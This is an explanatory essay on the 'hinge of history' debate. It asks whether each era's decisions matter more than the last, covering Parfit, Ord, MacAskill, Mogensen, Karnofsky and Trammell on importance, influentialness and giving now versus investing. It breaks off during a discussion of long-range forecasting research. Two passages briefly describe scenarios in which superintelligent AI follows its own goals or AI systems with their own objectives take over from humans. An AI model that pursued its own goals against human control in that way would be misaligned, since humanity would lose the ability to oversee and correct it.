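# Is the importance of each era's decisions rising over time?

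## The claim that each era's decisions matter more than the last

An era's importance is how much difference its decisions can make to the value of the long-run future. According to the rising-trend claim, importance has grown from era to era throughout human history because knowledge and technology have given people more power over what comes after them, and it will keep growing as their capabilities expand.

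Comparing 1600 with the present shows why people find this claim plausible. A king in 1600 could start a war, found a colony or decide which church his subjects attended, and an inventor could improve a ship or a gun. Neither could have ended human history or done much to protect it. MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that nobody then knew of the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes, or could have acted on it. Well-educated Europeans of the time still believed that witches could summon storms.

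On 27 October 1962, a Soviet submarine near Cuba had lost radio contact and American warships were dropping depth charges around it. Its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The political officer consented, which would have been enough on any of the three other submarines in the group, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, and he refused. Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that a launch would most likely have led to nuclear retaliation and then to full-scale nuclear war. Inventors can also affect more people than they once could. Six years after Hiroshima, a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War, and MacAskill expects that synthetic biology will soon make it possible to create pathogens that could kill everyone.

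However, comparing two dates, one of them the present, does not establish a trend. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill gives little reason to think that people in earlier eras had more influence than people in still earlier ones. The examples also rely heavily on the power to destroy. MacAskill grants that someone in 1600 may have had a chance to shape values for a very long time, for instance through religious institutions.

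### Why the timing matters

Most people who argue about this are longtermists, who think that effects on the far future are a main part, or the main part, of what makes actions good or bad. Much of the case for longtermism rests on how many people could live in that future. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and MacAskill calculates that if the population stayed at even a tenth of today's for that long, there would be ten thousand trillion people still to come. A longtermist choosing between famine relief and a programme to detect new diseases early would consider how each affects those people as well as the ones now alive.

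Nobody can know how such a choice will turn out, so longtermists usually compare options by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In one of MacAskill's examples, a donor can do 1 unit of good today or pass the money to someone in the future. If that person has a 50% chance of finding an option worth 2 units and otherwise finds one worth 0.5, the expected value of passing the money on is (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25, so the donor should wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65 and the donor should spend the money now.

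Money can also grow while a donor waits. MacAskill notes that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year becomes about 17,000 times as large over 200 years. If the return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of that economy becomes seven times as large over the same period. A donor who believes that importance is rising therefore has two reasons to wait, because there will be more money to give and each unit of it will do more good. A donor who thinks that importance is at its peak today could miss the best opportunity by waiting.

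Most decisions will have no detectable effect in a thousand years, let alone a billion. The debate keeps returning to two kinds of event that are plausible exceptions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. In a nuclear winter, for example, smoke from burning cities could darken the sky for years, ruin harvests everywhere and, in the worst case, cause a famine from which humanity never recovers. Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia among the outcomes that would destroy humanity's potential.

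Lock-in is a state in which some feature of civilisation, such as its rulers or values, cannot be changed for a very long time. A world government would be locked in if it had no rivals and its subjects could not remove it or amend its founding rules. The people who wrote those rules would have settled how the world is governed, a question that every later generation might otherwise have reopened. A locked-in future need not be bad if it preserves good values, but it leaves less for later people to decide.

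### How the debate began

People have long suspected that their own age is the decisive one. In the third century BCE, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states, calling the opportunity "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill cites him as an example of salience bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is easy to notice.

The modern discussion goes back to the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who remarked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. He named the idea in *On What Matters* (2011), writing that we live "during the hinge of history". He observed that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive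 its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy.

At the Oxford Union in 2015, Parfit went further. He said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe, because only humans could found a civilisation that might fill a galaxy and last for billions of years. MacAskill notes that Parfit never argued for the hinge claim in his published work. In the talk, Parfit gave one argument, that a species on a single planet is exposed to dangers such as a large asteroid, and that the situation will be less critical once people have settled elsewhere.

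The astronomer Carl Sagan had told a similar story in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined a sequence that might repeat on many worlds: intelligence evolves, discovers science, and suddenly has the means to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what may be done and survive what Sagan called the "time of perils", while others perish. The phrase is now the standard name for a limited period of unusually high existential risk, followed by lasting safety. MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, though Parfit's first remark came ten years before Sagan's book.

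Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the idea into a book-length argument. He dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic bomb, when he thinks threats from humanity first exceeded those from nature. He argues that humanity's power has grown quickly since then and its wisdom hardly at all. He expects that within the next few centuries humanity will either protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future.

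William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible), argued in a September 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people alive today are unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live. He revised the post as a working paper in 2020, and the final version appeared in 2022 in *Ethics and Existence*, a volume on Parfit's legacy. He replaced the loose word "important" with his own measure, influentialness, which is roughly the good that a unit of resources can be expected to do if someone spends it at a given time instead of investing it. One of his reasons was that such a coincidence has a very low starting probability. He also drew on the rising trend itself, arguing that if knowledge and opportunities have made each period more influential than earlier ones,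 the same should be true of periods to come.

Mogensen replied that MacAskill had at least partly changed the subject. Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will follow.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: how important today's decisions are, whether the importance of each era's decisions has been rising, and whether it will peak now or later.

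How important the present is, whether importance has been rising, and whether it will keep rising are largely separate questions. The present could be enormously important even if importance has been falling since the Stone Age, if it started high enough. Importance could also have risen for ten thousand years and start falling tomorrow. Someone could agree with Ord about every present danger and still think the people of 2300 will face larger ones and have more power to deal with them.

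If importance keeps rising for as long as civilisation lasts, however, every time except the last is followed by a more important one. The present would then be the most important time so far, but not the most important ever, unless it is also the last. The rising-trend claim therefore conflicts with the hinge-of-history claim, although people often hold both out of a general sense that the stakes are rising.

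How much the rising trend conflicts with the hinge claim depends on how long humanity survives. Ord puts the age of our species at about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and the typical lifespan of a mammal species at around a million years. If humanity lasts that long and importance keeps rising, about 8,000 later centuries will each matter more than this one. If humanity dies out two centuries from now, this century will rank third out of some 2,000. Someone who expects humanity to die out soon can therefore accept both the rising trend and the weaker form of the hinge claim, that the present is among the most important times there will ever be, but someone who expects a long future can't accept both.

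Parfit's wording also softens the conflict. He spoke of the next few centuries, and importance could keep rising for most of that period before it fell. He and a believer in the rising trend might make the same predictions for those centuries and disagree only about what happens afterwards.

### The shapes the curve could take

Importance could vary over time in many ways. The table sets out six simple patterns.

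| Shape | What would produce it | When the most important time comes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Each generation can undo about as much as it inherits | No time stands out |
| Rising | Knowledge and power accumulate, and nothing closes off later choices | At or near the end |
| Falling | Early choices set the course, and later people work within it | In the distant past |
| Single spike | One event settles nearly everything | At that event |
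| Rise, then fall | Power over the future grows until the dangers pass or something locks in | At the turning point |
| Repeated peaks | Wars, new religions or new constitutions matter greatly, with quieter stretches between them | At the greatest of these episodes, past or future |

MacAskill's paper is the main defence of the view that influence rises over time, but he does not claim that the rise will last forever. He expects the growth of understanding to slow eventually and level off, and he thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. That peak is later than Parfit's, but still early in a future of a billion years. Mogensen finds it surprising that later people should be more influential, since causes run forward in time, and this consideration favours the view that influence falls.

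The clearest case of a single spike in importance is a view that MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI. On this view, the first machine intelligence far beyond the human level could determine how the resources of the reachable universe are used, following either its own goals or those of whoever controls it. MacAskill adds that earlier decisions would still have some importance, since people could prevent extinction or shape the values of those alive when that intelligence arrived.

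Parfit and Ord fit the view that importance rises and then falls. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he believes this to be the most dangerous period humanity "ever will encounter". The most dangerous era need not be the most important, because a danger gives people influence only if they can reduce it. Ord argues that human action can address the greatest risks because human action causes them.

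Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is the other prominent defender of the view that the peak is near. Karnofsky (2021) argued in his *"Most important century"* series that this century could be the most important ever for humanity. He thinks there is a good chance that advanced AI will end the period in which humans as we know them are the main force in world events, and that very stable civilisations will then fill the galaxy for billions of years.

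One critic of Karnofsky makes this claim in its simplest form, answering that every century since the Enlightenment has been the most important so far, and that calling this one the most important of all assumes progress will stop. The objection has some force against anyone who infers a peak only from how fast things are changing now. But Karnofsky also argues that later centuries might matter less because the transition would be the last chance to influence how it goes. The critic needs to show that later people could still change course after such a transition, and the fact that each earlier century was surpassed does not show that.

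MacAskill has since moved away from his conclusion. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained that his earlier scepticism had relied on long-run trends and on how unlikely it is to live at a special moment. He had been informally comparing that approach with detailed reasoning about how particular changes work, and judged that the detailed reasoning had better predicted events in solar power, AI and the early spread of the coronavirus. He also gave a reason to regard the next five or ten years as unusual: investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

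## What "importance" can mean

Whether importance has risen, fallen or peaked depends partly on what is being measured, and philosophers have not agreed on a measure. In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) tested six definitions of the hinge from philosophers, futurists and activists, and one of their own. None of the seven fully met their three criteria, which were that a definition should make human action central, help people decide what to do and have implications for how they use their resources. They concluded that strong action against existential risks can be justified without showing that the present is the most critical moment in history, and that people would do better to examine specific risks and decisions.

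Someone can decide whether to fund vaccine research this year without a measure of importance, but claiming that decisions matter more now than in 1600 requires one. The available measures sometimes rank the same two eras in opposite orders.

### Power, knowledge and change

Pivotality is how much depends on what people do at a time, whether or not they could know it. Influentialness is how much good a unit of resources can be expected to do through direct spending, which also depends on what people know. MacAskill separates the two with an imaginary hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of humanity but has no way of knowing this. Suppose the survival of our species depends on which of two valleys her band enters, and both look equally good to her. Her time is highly pivotal but not especially influential, because she can't use her resources to produce much expected value.

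In his other case, someone in 1910 knows what Adolf Hitler will do and has a chance to discourage him from entering politics, but chooses not to. MacAskill counts this person as highly influential even though they did not change the course of history, because influentialness depends on how much good people can do, not how much they actually do. The foreknowledge is essential, since an acquaintance of Hitler's who had the same opportunity but didn't know what was coming would be in the hunter-gatherer's position.

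People also judge a period by how much the world changes between its beginning and its end. Parfit appealed to this measure when he noted how fast the world was changing. But a period can have enormous change without important decisions, or important decisions with little change. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs transformed life on Earth, but no decision caused it. When Arkhipov refused to launch the torpedo, the world stayed much as it was, and his decision mattered because of what would probably have happened if he had agreed.

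| Measure | Hunter-gatherer who could not know | Person in 1910 who knew and did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotality | High | High |
| Influentialness | Low | High |
| Amount of change | Small or enormous, depending on what she happens to do | None that this person brought about |

Philip Trammell, an economist who studies when philanthropists should give, similarly distinguishes power from knowledge. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*, he said that a time is important only if the future is very sensitive to what people do then and the effects are predictable. A butterfly's wingbeat that leads to a storm weeks later meets only the first condition. Karnofsky makes the same distinction in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. He accepts that the actions of past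 centuries will also affect a future shaped by AI, but argues that their effects were chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken close to the transition.

One could try to define pivotality precisely as the range of outcomes that are still possible. The online essay *A toy model of hingeyness*, whose title uses a nickname for importance, finds that this definition makes older decisions more important, because anything still possible after a choice was also possible before it, so the range can never grow. A reader objected that an early decision can easily have less effect than a later one. Suppose a president chooses between tea and coffee on Monday and decides whether to start a nuclear war on Tuesday. The range of possible futures is at least as wide on Monday, but the choice of drink does nothing to settle which of them happens. A better definition would consider how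 much the outcome depends on the choice itself, and pivotality defined that way can rise.

The usual argument that importance is rising doesn't distinguish pivotality from influentialness. New technology can raise pivotality by giving people more ways to affect the future, whether or not they understand what they are doing. New knowledge can raise influentialness by helping them find the good options. An era that gained terrible weapons without learning anything about how to control them would be more pivotal than the one before it but might be no more influential.

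### Per century, per year and per person

Importance can rise for a whole period while falling for the average person in it. In an invented example, the 500 million people in period A can together shift 1% of the future's value, and the 8 billion people in period B can together shift 10% of it. Importance per period has risen tenfold, but the population has risen sixteenfold, so the average person's share has fallen by 37.5%, from one fifty-billionth of the future's value to one eighty-billionth.

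The trend in importance can also depend on how long the periods last and how many resources people have. Suppose people could shift 1% of the future's value during period A and 10% during a later period B. If A lasted a century and B a thousand years, importance per year would be flat, at 0.01% of the future's value. If A lasted a thousand years and B a century, importance per year would rise a hundredfold. If the people of B had a hundred times the resources of the people of A, the average unit of resources would have a tenth as much effect on the future in B as in A.

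An average can also hide how unevenly power is distributed. If one ruler in period B controlled nine of the ten percentage points, everyone else would share the last one and have, on average, a sixteenth of the importance of a person in A. MacAskill similarly points out that even if the present is the most influential time ever, a rural farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities that make it so. He therefore prefers to measure influentialness for a particular person at a particular time, which helps a donor decide both when to give money and to whom.

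Karnofsky uses "most important century" in two senses and gives rough odds for each, assuming that this century brings PASTA, his term for AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. He gives at least a 50% chance that this is the most important century for humanity, because digital people (computer simulations of human minds) or AI systems with objectives of their own would take over from humans. Humans would have their best opportunity to influence that change before it happened. He gives at least a 25% chance that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because the values of the civilisations that follow might be locked in.

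Someone who believes that importance is rising over time could still accept that this century is the most important for humanity. Karnofsky notes that some past century, perhaps one in which humans were emerging, may have been the most important for chimpanzees, and that some future century might be the most important for whatever comes after humans. Importance for humans could peak in this century while importance for intelligent life in general kept rising. But the claim that this century is the most important for the whole galaxy conflicts with a rising trend, because it implies that no later century could matter as much to anyone.

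Karnofsky also shows that the answer depends on the length of the period, so observers in different eras could each claim to live in the most important period and all be right. If the first bacteria could have talked, one might have claimed to live in the most important five-billion-year period, when bacteria would evolve into complex animals. The first complex animals might have claimed the most important eon, in which humans would appear, and someone alive during the Scientific Revolution might have claimed the most important millennium. If AI leads to a civilisation of digital people by about 2080, one of them might claim the most important decade, and their more advanced successors might claim the most important day.

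They could all be right, because the shorter periods can fall inside the longer ones. The list also mixes change with importance, since bacteria did not decide whether complex animals evolved. It illustrates that change has sped up, which raises importance per year only if people can steer the change. Even then, the trend depends on the unit. Suppose every doubling of the world economy gives people the same chance to shape the future. If the doublings come faster, importance per year rises while importance per doubling stays the same.

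A century is too long a unit for someone with money to give. Wiblin pointed out to Trammell that people who call this century the most important might expect one critical year, say 2057, and should then save until 2057. Trammell said he would advocate investing even if importance stayed on a high plateau for the next 400 years, because money invested now could do far more good in year 350. In his view, committing a lot of money now makes sense only if this year or the next ten years are disproportionately important. MacAskill also asks about people alive today rather than this century or the next few, because it makes little difference to a donor whether the most influential time is a hundred years away or a thousand.

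### Spending now or investing for later

MacAskill chose his measure to help altruists decide whether to spend their resources or invest them, and he explains it using a model of Trammell's. In the basic version, the good that someone can expect to do at a time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns diminish as they spend more, and a scale factor for the opportunities available at that time. One can write this as

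good = h × x^(1−η) / (1−η)

where x is the amount spent, h is the scale factor and η, a number between 0 and 1 here, sets how quickly returns diminish. If η is 0.5, spending four times as much does twice as much good. Doubling h doubles the good at every level of spending. MacAskill identifies influentialness with this scale factor.

A fund earning a real 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so h would have to vary a great deal to justify spending now. If returns did not diminish, h would have to be more than 17,000 times as high today as 200 years from now. If η were 0.5 and the donor spent everything at once, h would still have to be about 130 times as high. Both calculations leave out the risk of losing the fund.

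Trammell uses a property market to show how cheaply patient people can gain influence over the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so someone who buys land and leases it out for a century pays, on net, only about 10% of the purchase price to own it afterwards. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell concluded that under standard assumptions patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

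A donor who invests most of a fund still has to decide how much to spend each year. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula that dates back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928 and that Trammell put into its present form. If the good done rises with the logarithm of spending (η = 1), the donor should spend a share of the fund each year equal to their discount rate, the rate at which they give less weight to later spending. With a discount rate of 1% and a return of 5%, they would spend about 1% of the fund each year and let it grow by about 4%. With a discount rate of 5%, they would spend the whole return and the fund would stay level. The formula treats opportunities as equally good at all times, so a donor who expects h to rise would have to save more for later.

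Even a donor who cares equally about all generations needs a discount rate above zero, because the future might not arrive. MacAskill includes the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in in the discount rate and leaves it out of influentialness. An unpreventable risk of extinction would therefore give donors a reason to spend sooner without making the present more influential. Trammell adds the chance that someone steals the money or that the donor's successors adopt different values. He therefore thinks that, in practice, this century would only need to be the most important of the next ten or so for a donor to prefer spending now, though he doubts that it is.

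If everyone knew that the risk of an existential catastrophe was 1% a year, donors would have a reason to spend sooner. But lenders would also demand about one percentage point more interest, which would give donors an equal reason to wait. Trammell acknowledges that markets may not always respond this way. He believes that interest rates rose in the Second World War but not by much during the Cuban missile crisis, and suggests that this was because people at the time did not know how great the danger was. Money could probably have done little about the missile crisis anyway, since the outcome depended on presidents and other leaders. A period in which a naval officer has great influence can therefore offer donors almost no opportunity to help.

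Some donors now face a version of this decision that covers years instead of centuries. The Forethought interview *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether they should hold their money until AI systems can do research for them, for instance on defences against biological weapons or on population ethics. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. It could also fail for large donors if giving well at scale requires trying things in the real world one after another, which more machine reasoning would not speed up.

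MacAskill counts only direct spending because investment would otherwise give earlier generations an automatic advantage. If money reliably grows, a donor in an earlier century can invest it and pass on a larger sum to people who will use it better. When he claims that people in the past were less influential, he means that they could do less good by spending directly. He leaves open whether they could have done more good by investing. His measure therefore depends on a clear line between spending and investing.

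### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen argues that MacAskill's definition leaves several things unsettled, beginning with whose probabilities to use. Expected good depends on how likely each outcome is, and people in different eras would judge that differently. MacAskill says the probabilities are ours. He compares handing money to a future person with buying information. If you have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well, someone in the future has an 80% chance, and using it well is worth 1 unit of good, you should be willing to give up to 0.2 units of good to pass it on. He admits that this comparison is "somewhat cold-hearted" because it treats people as machines for turning resources into good outcomes.

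Using our own probabilities works well for comparing ourselves with the future, but causes problems when we assess the past. MacAskill's main reason for thinking that past people were less influential is that they knew less. But if we use what we know now to judge their options, the best of those options might have had enormous expected value. For example, if we know that one valley leads to the survival of the species and the other to its extinction, then by our probabilities the hunter-gatherer could have done an astronomical amount of expected good, so her time was highly influential.

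Moral error raises a similar problem. MacAskill puts most weight on moral progress in explaining why people today are more influential than Europeans in 1600, who accepted slavery and violence against heretics. But he defines influentialness by how much good people can do, and a bad moral outlook makes people less likely to choose the best option without removing that option. If the person in 1910 is influential despite doing nothing, then a slave owner who could have freed people and didn't should count as influential too.

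Mogensen considers a repair, which he credits to an anonymous referee and the philosopher Ben Eggleston. We imagine that the people of a past era had tried to do as much good as possible. We use their factual and moral beliefs to work out which action they would have chosen, and our own to judge how much good to expect from it. This repair gives the verdicts MacAskill wants. The hunter-gatherer might have shared her food or cared for the sick, which we would judge modestly good, while the person in 1910 would have talked Hitler out of politics.

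The repair needs another adjustment, because influentialness is supposed to cover only direct spending, and people trying to do the most good might have chosen to invest. We would have to imagine them trying to do the most good specifically by spending directly. Mogensen finds this a strange goal to attribute to anyone but does not think that is reason enough to reject the repair. Someone in 1600 who sincerely tried to do good might also have funded the persecution of heretics, which we would count as harm. On the repaired measure, an era whose rulers had vast power and terrible values could therefore score close to zero, or below it, even if a great deal depended on what they did. A rise in influentialness that comes from improved beliefs does not show that more depends on people's decisions.

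Mogensen thinks the deepest problem is the line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Yet he counts shaping the values of an age, for instance through religious institutions, as direct spending by which people in 1600 might have done great good. Mogensen accepts that these positions do not strictly contradict each other, since someone could persuade a country to abolish judicial torture without creating any impartial altruists. But he sees no reason to draw the line there. It is also unclear how to classify spending money instead of time on recruiting altruists, or making existing altruists more powerful.

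Longtermists can't use the natural definition of investment, which is anything whose main benefits come in the distant future, because the distant future is what they are mostly trying to benefit. Nearly everything they do, including work to prevent extinction, would count as investment, and they would no longer have anything to decide.

What counts as investment could change the direction of the trend. Mogensen notes that people in the past affect the long-run future largely by changing the opportunities, abilities and goals of those who come later, and that one might classify all of this as investment. Then a printer in 1500 who helped to spread literacy would get no credit for what literate people later did. A measure that leaves out much of what earlier generations achieved would tend to make later generations look more influential, even if they had no more power over the future.

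Mogensen's final objection is that even a clear rise in the value of direct spending would not by itself favour waiting. A time could be more influential because people can do more good by spending directly, or because spending has a bigger advantage over investing. MacAskill's historical evidence concerns the good that people could do by spending directly, but a donor needs to know how spending compares with investing. Suppose a unit spent directly would have done 1 unit of good in 1900, 2 in 1950 and 4 in 2000, and a unit invested in each of those years would have done just as much. Direct spending has become four times as valuable, but donors have never had a reason to prefer either option. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* similarly warns against concluding that people should save their money just because the most important time may be far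 off.

The two values are connected, though, because an investment is worth the good it does when someone eventually spends it. In the example, a unit invested in 1950 and spent in 2000 would do 4 units of good even if it earned nothing, so investing in 1950 could be worth only 2 if the donor expected to lose half the money. If the fund earned a real 5% a year, it would be more than eleven times as large by 2000, and investing would be worth only 2 if the donor expected to lose about 96% of it to war, theft or successors with other aims. A continuing rise in influentialness is therefore a reason to wait, other things being equal. But with returns that high, waiting would usually be better even if influentialness stayed flat, so a donor's decision may depend less on the trend than on whether a fund can last for centuries and still serve its original purpose.

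## The argument from growing knowledge and power to act

MacAskill's main argument for a rising trend is inductive. He first claims that comparable people have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. He then claims that knowledge and opportunities will keep growing. If he is right about both, the people we could pass our resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

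The argument concerns how much good comparable people in different eras could do with the same resources. The fact that a king in 1600 had far more power than a schoolteacher has today therefore does not count against it.

### Today compared with 1600, 1920 and 1970

MacAskill thinks it is fairly clear that we should want a well-educated European in 1600 to pass money on to us instead of spending it. One reason is that people then had few opportunities to affect the long-run future. By 2020, in contrast, astronomers had found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across and over 95% of those more than 1 kilometre across, and there were several possible ways to deflect one.

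He accepts that the gap is narrower for 1920 and 1970, because people then could have known that new technology might threaten human survival. He mentions that the computer pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good identified possible risks from AI, though both did so well after 1920. Even in 1970, a donor could have done little about AI or synthetic biology.

Scientific knowledge has also grown. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that werewolves lived in Belgium, that piles of straw produced mice and that a murdered body would bleed near its murderer. More importantly for the long run, they could not have known how vast the future might be. Some of the relevant knowledge is recent. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, so a donor trying to prevent nuclear war in 1970 did not know about what could be its deadliest effect. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, scientists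 reached a consensus that humans are changing the climate. Researchers did not learn until the 2010s how well deep learning, the method behind modern AI, could work.

MacAskill gives the most weight to moral knowledge. Europeans in 1600 thought that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than Christian men, and they celebrated torture. Riley Harris's *Summary* of MacAskill's paper adds that if they had had our scientific knowledge, they might have used it to pursue a worse moral view. Women and minorities have gained further rights since 1920, including since 1970. Philosophers have also made progress. Population ethics, which includes the question of how to value the lives of people who might never exist, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that anyone without that work would have reliably put existential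 risk ahead of other causes. However, people campaigned against nuclear weapons decades earlier, without needing population ethics to see that a nuclear war would be terrible.

He expects later people to know more because of factors such as better education and nutrition, technology that enhances their abilities, and more capable computers and AI. He also lists questions we can't yet answer, such as how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse, and how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous amount of value. The answers could change what a donor should fund. If civilisation would almost certainly recover from a collapse, for instance, a longtermist would have less reason to prepare for one and more reason to work on disasters that could kill everyone.

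Parfit believed that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and hoped it would progress. MacAskill shares this hope, but uses the prospect of progress to argue against Parfit's claim that we live at the hinge of history. If later generations discover that we are badly wrong about morality, they will be able to spend resources much better than we can, and some of our best-intended efforts may turn out to be harmful.

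### Helping people alive at the time

MacAskill repeats the comparison counting only benefits to people alive at the time, in case this trend appears only because he focuses on existential risks, many of which are new. One might expect influentialness to have fallen on this measure, because the world has become much richer and has solved many of its worst social problems.

MacAskill believes it has risen even so. In the 1920s nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people, because the technology did not exist. By the 1970s it did, and some programmes, such as the eradication of smallpox, did an enormous amount of good for their cost. But he doubts donors could have picked the successes in advance, given the long history of failed aid projects. Since then, advances in public health and economics, including randomised trials of aid programmes, have made it easier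 to tell what works.

This check makes it more plausible that knowledge helps people do good, but it does not show that importance has risen. A medicine can save a child's life without having any predictable effect a thousand years later. The check also depends on whether we judge the smallpox programme by its results or by what donors could have known in the 1970s. If we judge by results, money spent on it then may have done more good than almost anything a donor can buy today. The trend rises clearly only if we judge by what donors could have known.

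### The argument from power

The case that each era's decisions are becoming more important can also rest on people's growing power, even if they have not become wiser. A person with a sword can kill a few others, whereas nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens could threaten everyone. Technology also makes better outcomes possible. If people settle other star systems, their civilisation could become far larger than one confined to the Earth. As the gap between the best and worst outcomes people can cause widens, more depends on which outcome they bring about.

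Parfit and Sagan both emphasised power of this kind, and its growth is easier to establish than moral progress. People in 1962 could clearly destroy more than people in 1600, whether or not they were morally better. The argument also allows for a long rise in importance, since there may be much that technology cannot do yet.

However, power can raise the stakes without giving anyone much control over the result. Suppose a thousand laboratories each have a 0.1% chance per year of accidentally releasing a pathogen that could end civilisation. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 63%. If one laboratory made itself perfectly safe, that chance would fall by only about 0.04 percentage points. A regulator who could halve the risk at every laboratory would reduce the overall chance to about 39%. Without a regulator, the stakes would be the same, but no single laboratory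 could do much to reduce the danger.

Competition can have a similar effect. Two governments might each prefer that neither builds a new weapon, but build it anyway because each fears that the other will. Their combined power grows, but each has less freedom to choose a safe course.

Rapid technological change can also make the future harder to steer. MacAskill argues that in a stable world, people who care about the distant future have an advantage because few others fund projects that take a very long time to produce results. When technology is changing quickly, those projects depend on predicting inventions that nobody can foresee. In a fast-growing civilisation, each decade might therefore have higher stakes, but people might find it harder to plan beyond the next one.

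Growing power can also make the effects of decisions shorter-lived, because each generation can undo more of what the last one did. A law, a canal or even a changed climate may matter less to people who can easily replace or repair it. More power therefore most clearly makes an era's decisions more important when it lets people do something their successors can't reverse, such as causing human extinction.

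### How much the comparisons establish

The historical evidence for the first premise is thin. MacAskill makes three comparisons, each between the present and an earlier date. If influentialness had been flat for thousands of years and jumped in 2000, the present would still be more influential in all three. He does say that the case is less clear-cut for 1920 and 1970 than for 1600, which suggests a gradual rise rather than a sudden jump. But that covers only about four of the 2,000 centuries that Ord counts in human history, and the examples of ignorance in 1600 all come from Europe.

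As Mogensen objected, this tells us little about how earlier eras compare with one another. MacAskill raises the possibility that the formation of the world religions was a particularly influential moment. If it was, influentialness may have fallen for many centuries before rising again. Occasional peaks could fit his three comparisons as well as a steady rise does.

The evidence from moral progress has a different problem, because we judge it by our own standards. Suppose that moral views drift at random, with no tendency to improve. People in any era would look back and see their ancestors' views gradually approaching their own, and they would call this progress. But their descendants' views would drift away from theirs, so by their standards later people would spend resources worse. We would therefore observe the moral progress in MacAskill's first premise even if his second premise were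 false.

Some moral change comes from better factual knowledge rather than random drift. People who stop believing that witches can summon storms lose a reason to burn them, whatever their values. Better arguments can also expose inconsistencies in what people already believe. To the extent that moral views have changed for these reasons, we can expect our descendants to correct more of our mistakes, but changes of taste alone give us no reason to trust them with our money.

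Knowledge may also stop growing. MacAskill expects it to level off eventually. He grants that its growth may already have been slowing for the last 50 years, and he calls the rapid progress of the last 250 years a historical anomaly. This weakens any simple projection from the past, but he can also point to particular questions that researchers have barely begun to study. They could answer many of these in the next century even if science as a whole slowed down. His second premise is therefore much safer for the next few generations than for the next few thousand years. If knowledge levelled off, influentialness would too, other things being equal, and later people would also have less of the future left to improve.

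Opportunities can disappear as well as grow, and knowledge helps people choose only among those that remain. Nobody can pay to eradicate smallpox again, and an astronomer can't discover the same asteroid twice. Someone may be able to stop a tyrant from taking power, while people in later eras may never get a similar chance.

Influentialness could fall even as knowledge grows if the best opportunities disappear. Suppose that the best project in one era is worth 10 units of good, and that a donor has a 20% chance of finding it and otherwise does no good. The expected good is 2 units. In a later era, the donor has an 80% chance of finding the best project, but that project is worth only 2 units, so the expected good is 1.6. The donor is four times as likely to find the best project, yet influentialness has fallen by a fifth. MacAskill believes that new opportunities have more than replaced the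 old ones, but his examples do not include a systematic count of those that disappeared.

### Forecasting decades ahead

The knowledge premise also requires that people can use what they know to predict the effects of their actions. Well-understood physical laws make asteroids' paths predictable, but most plans for improving the future depend on how people and governments will behave. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether anyone can predict such behaviour up to 25 years ahead.

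The researchers used forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated the chance of each of 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted participants as experts on a topic if it was a large part of their professional work. Four participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 were experts on borders.

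Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance to an event that happened would score 0.01, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.25. They also scored a simple rule that gave every case a probability equal to the average frequency of such events over the period. The rule had an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

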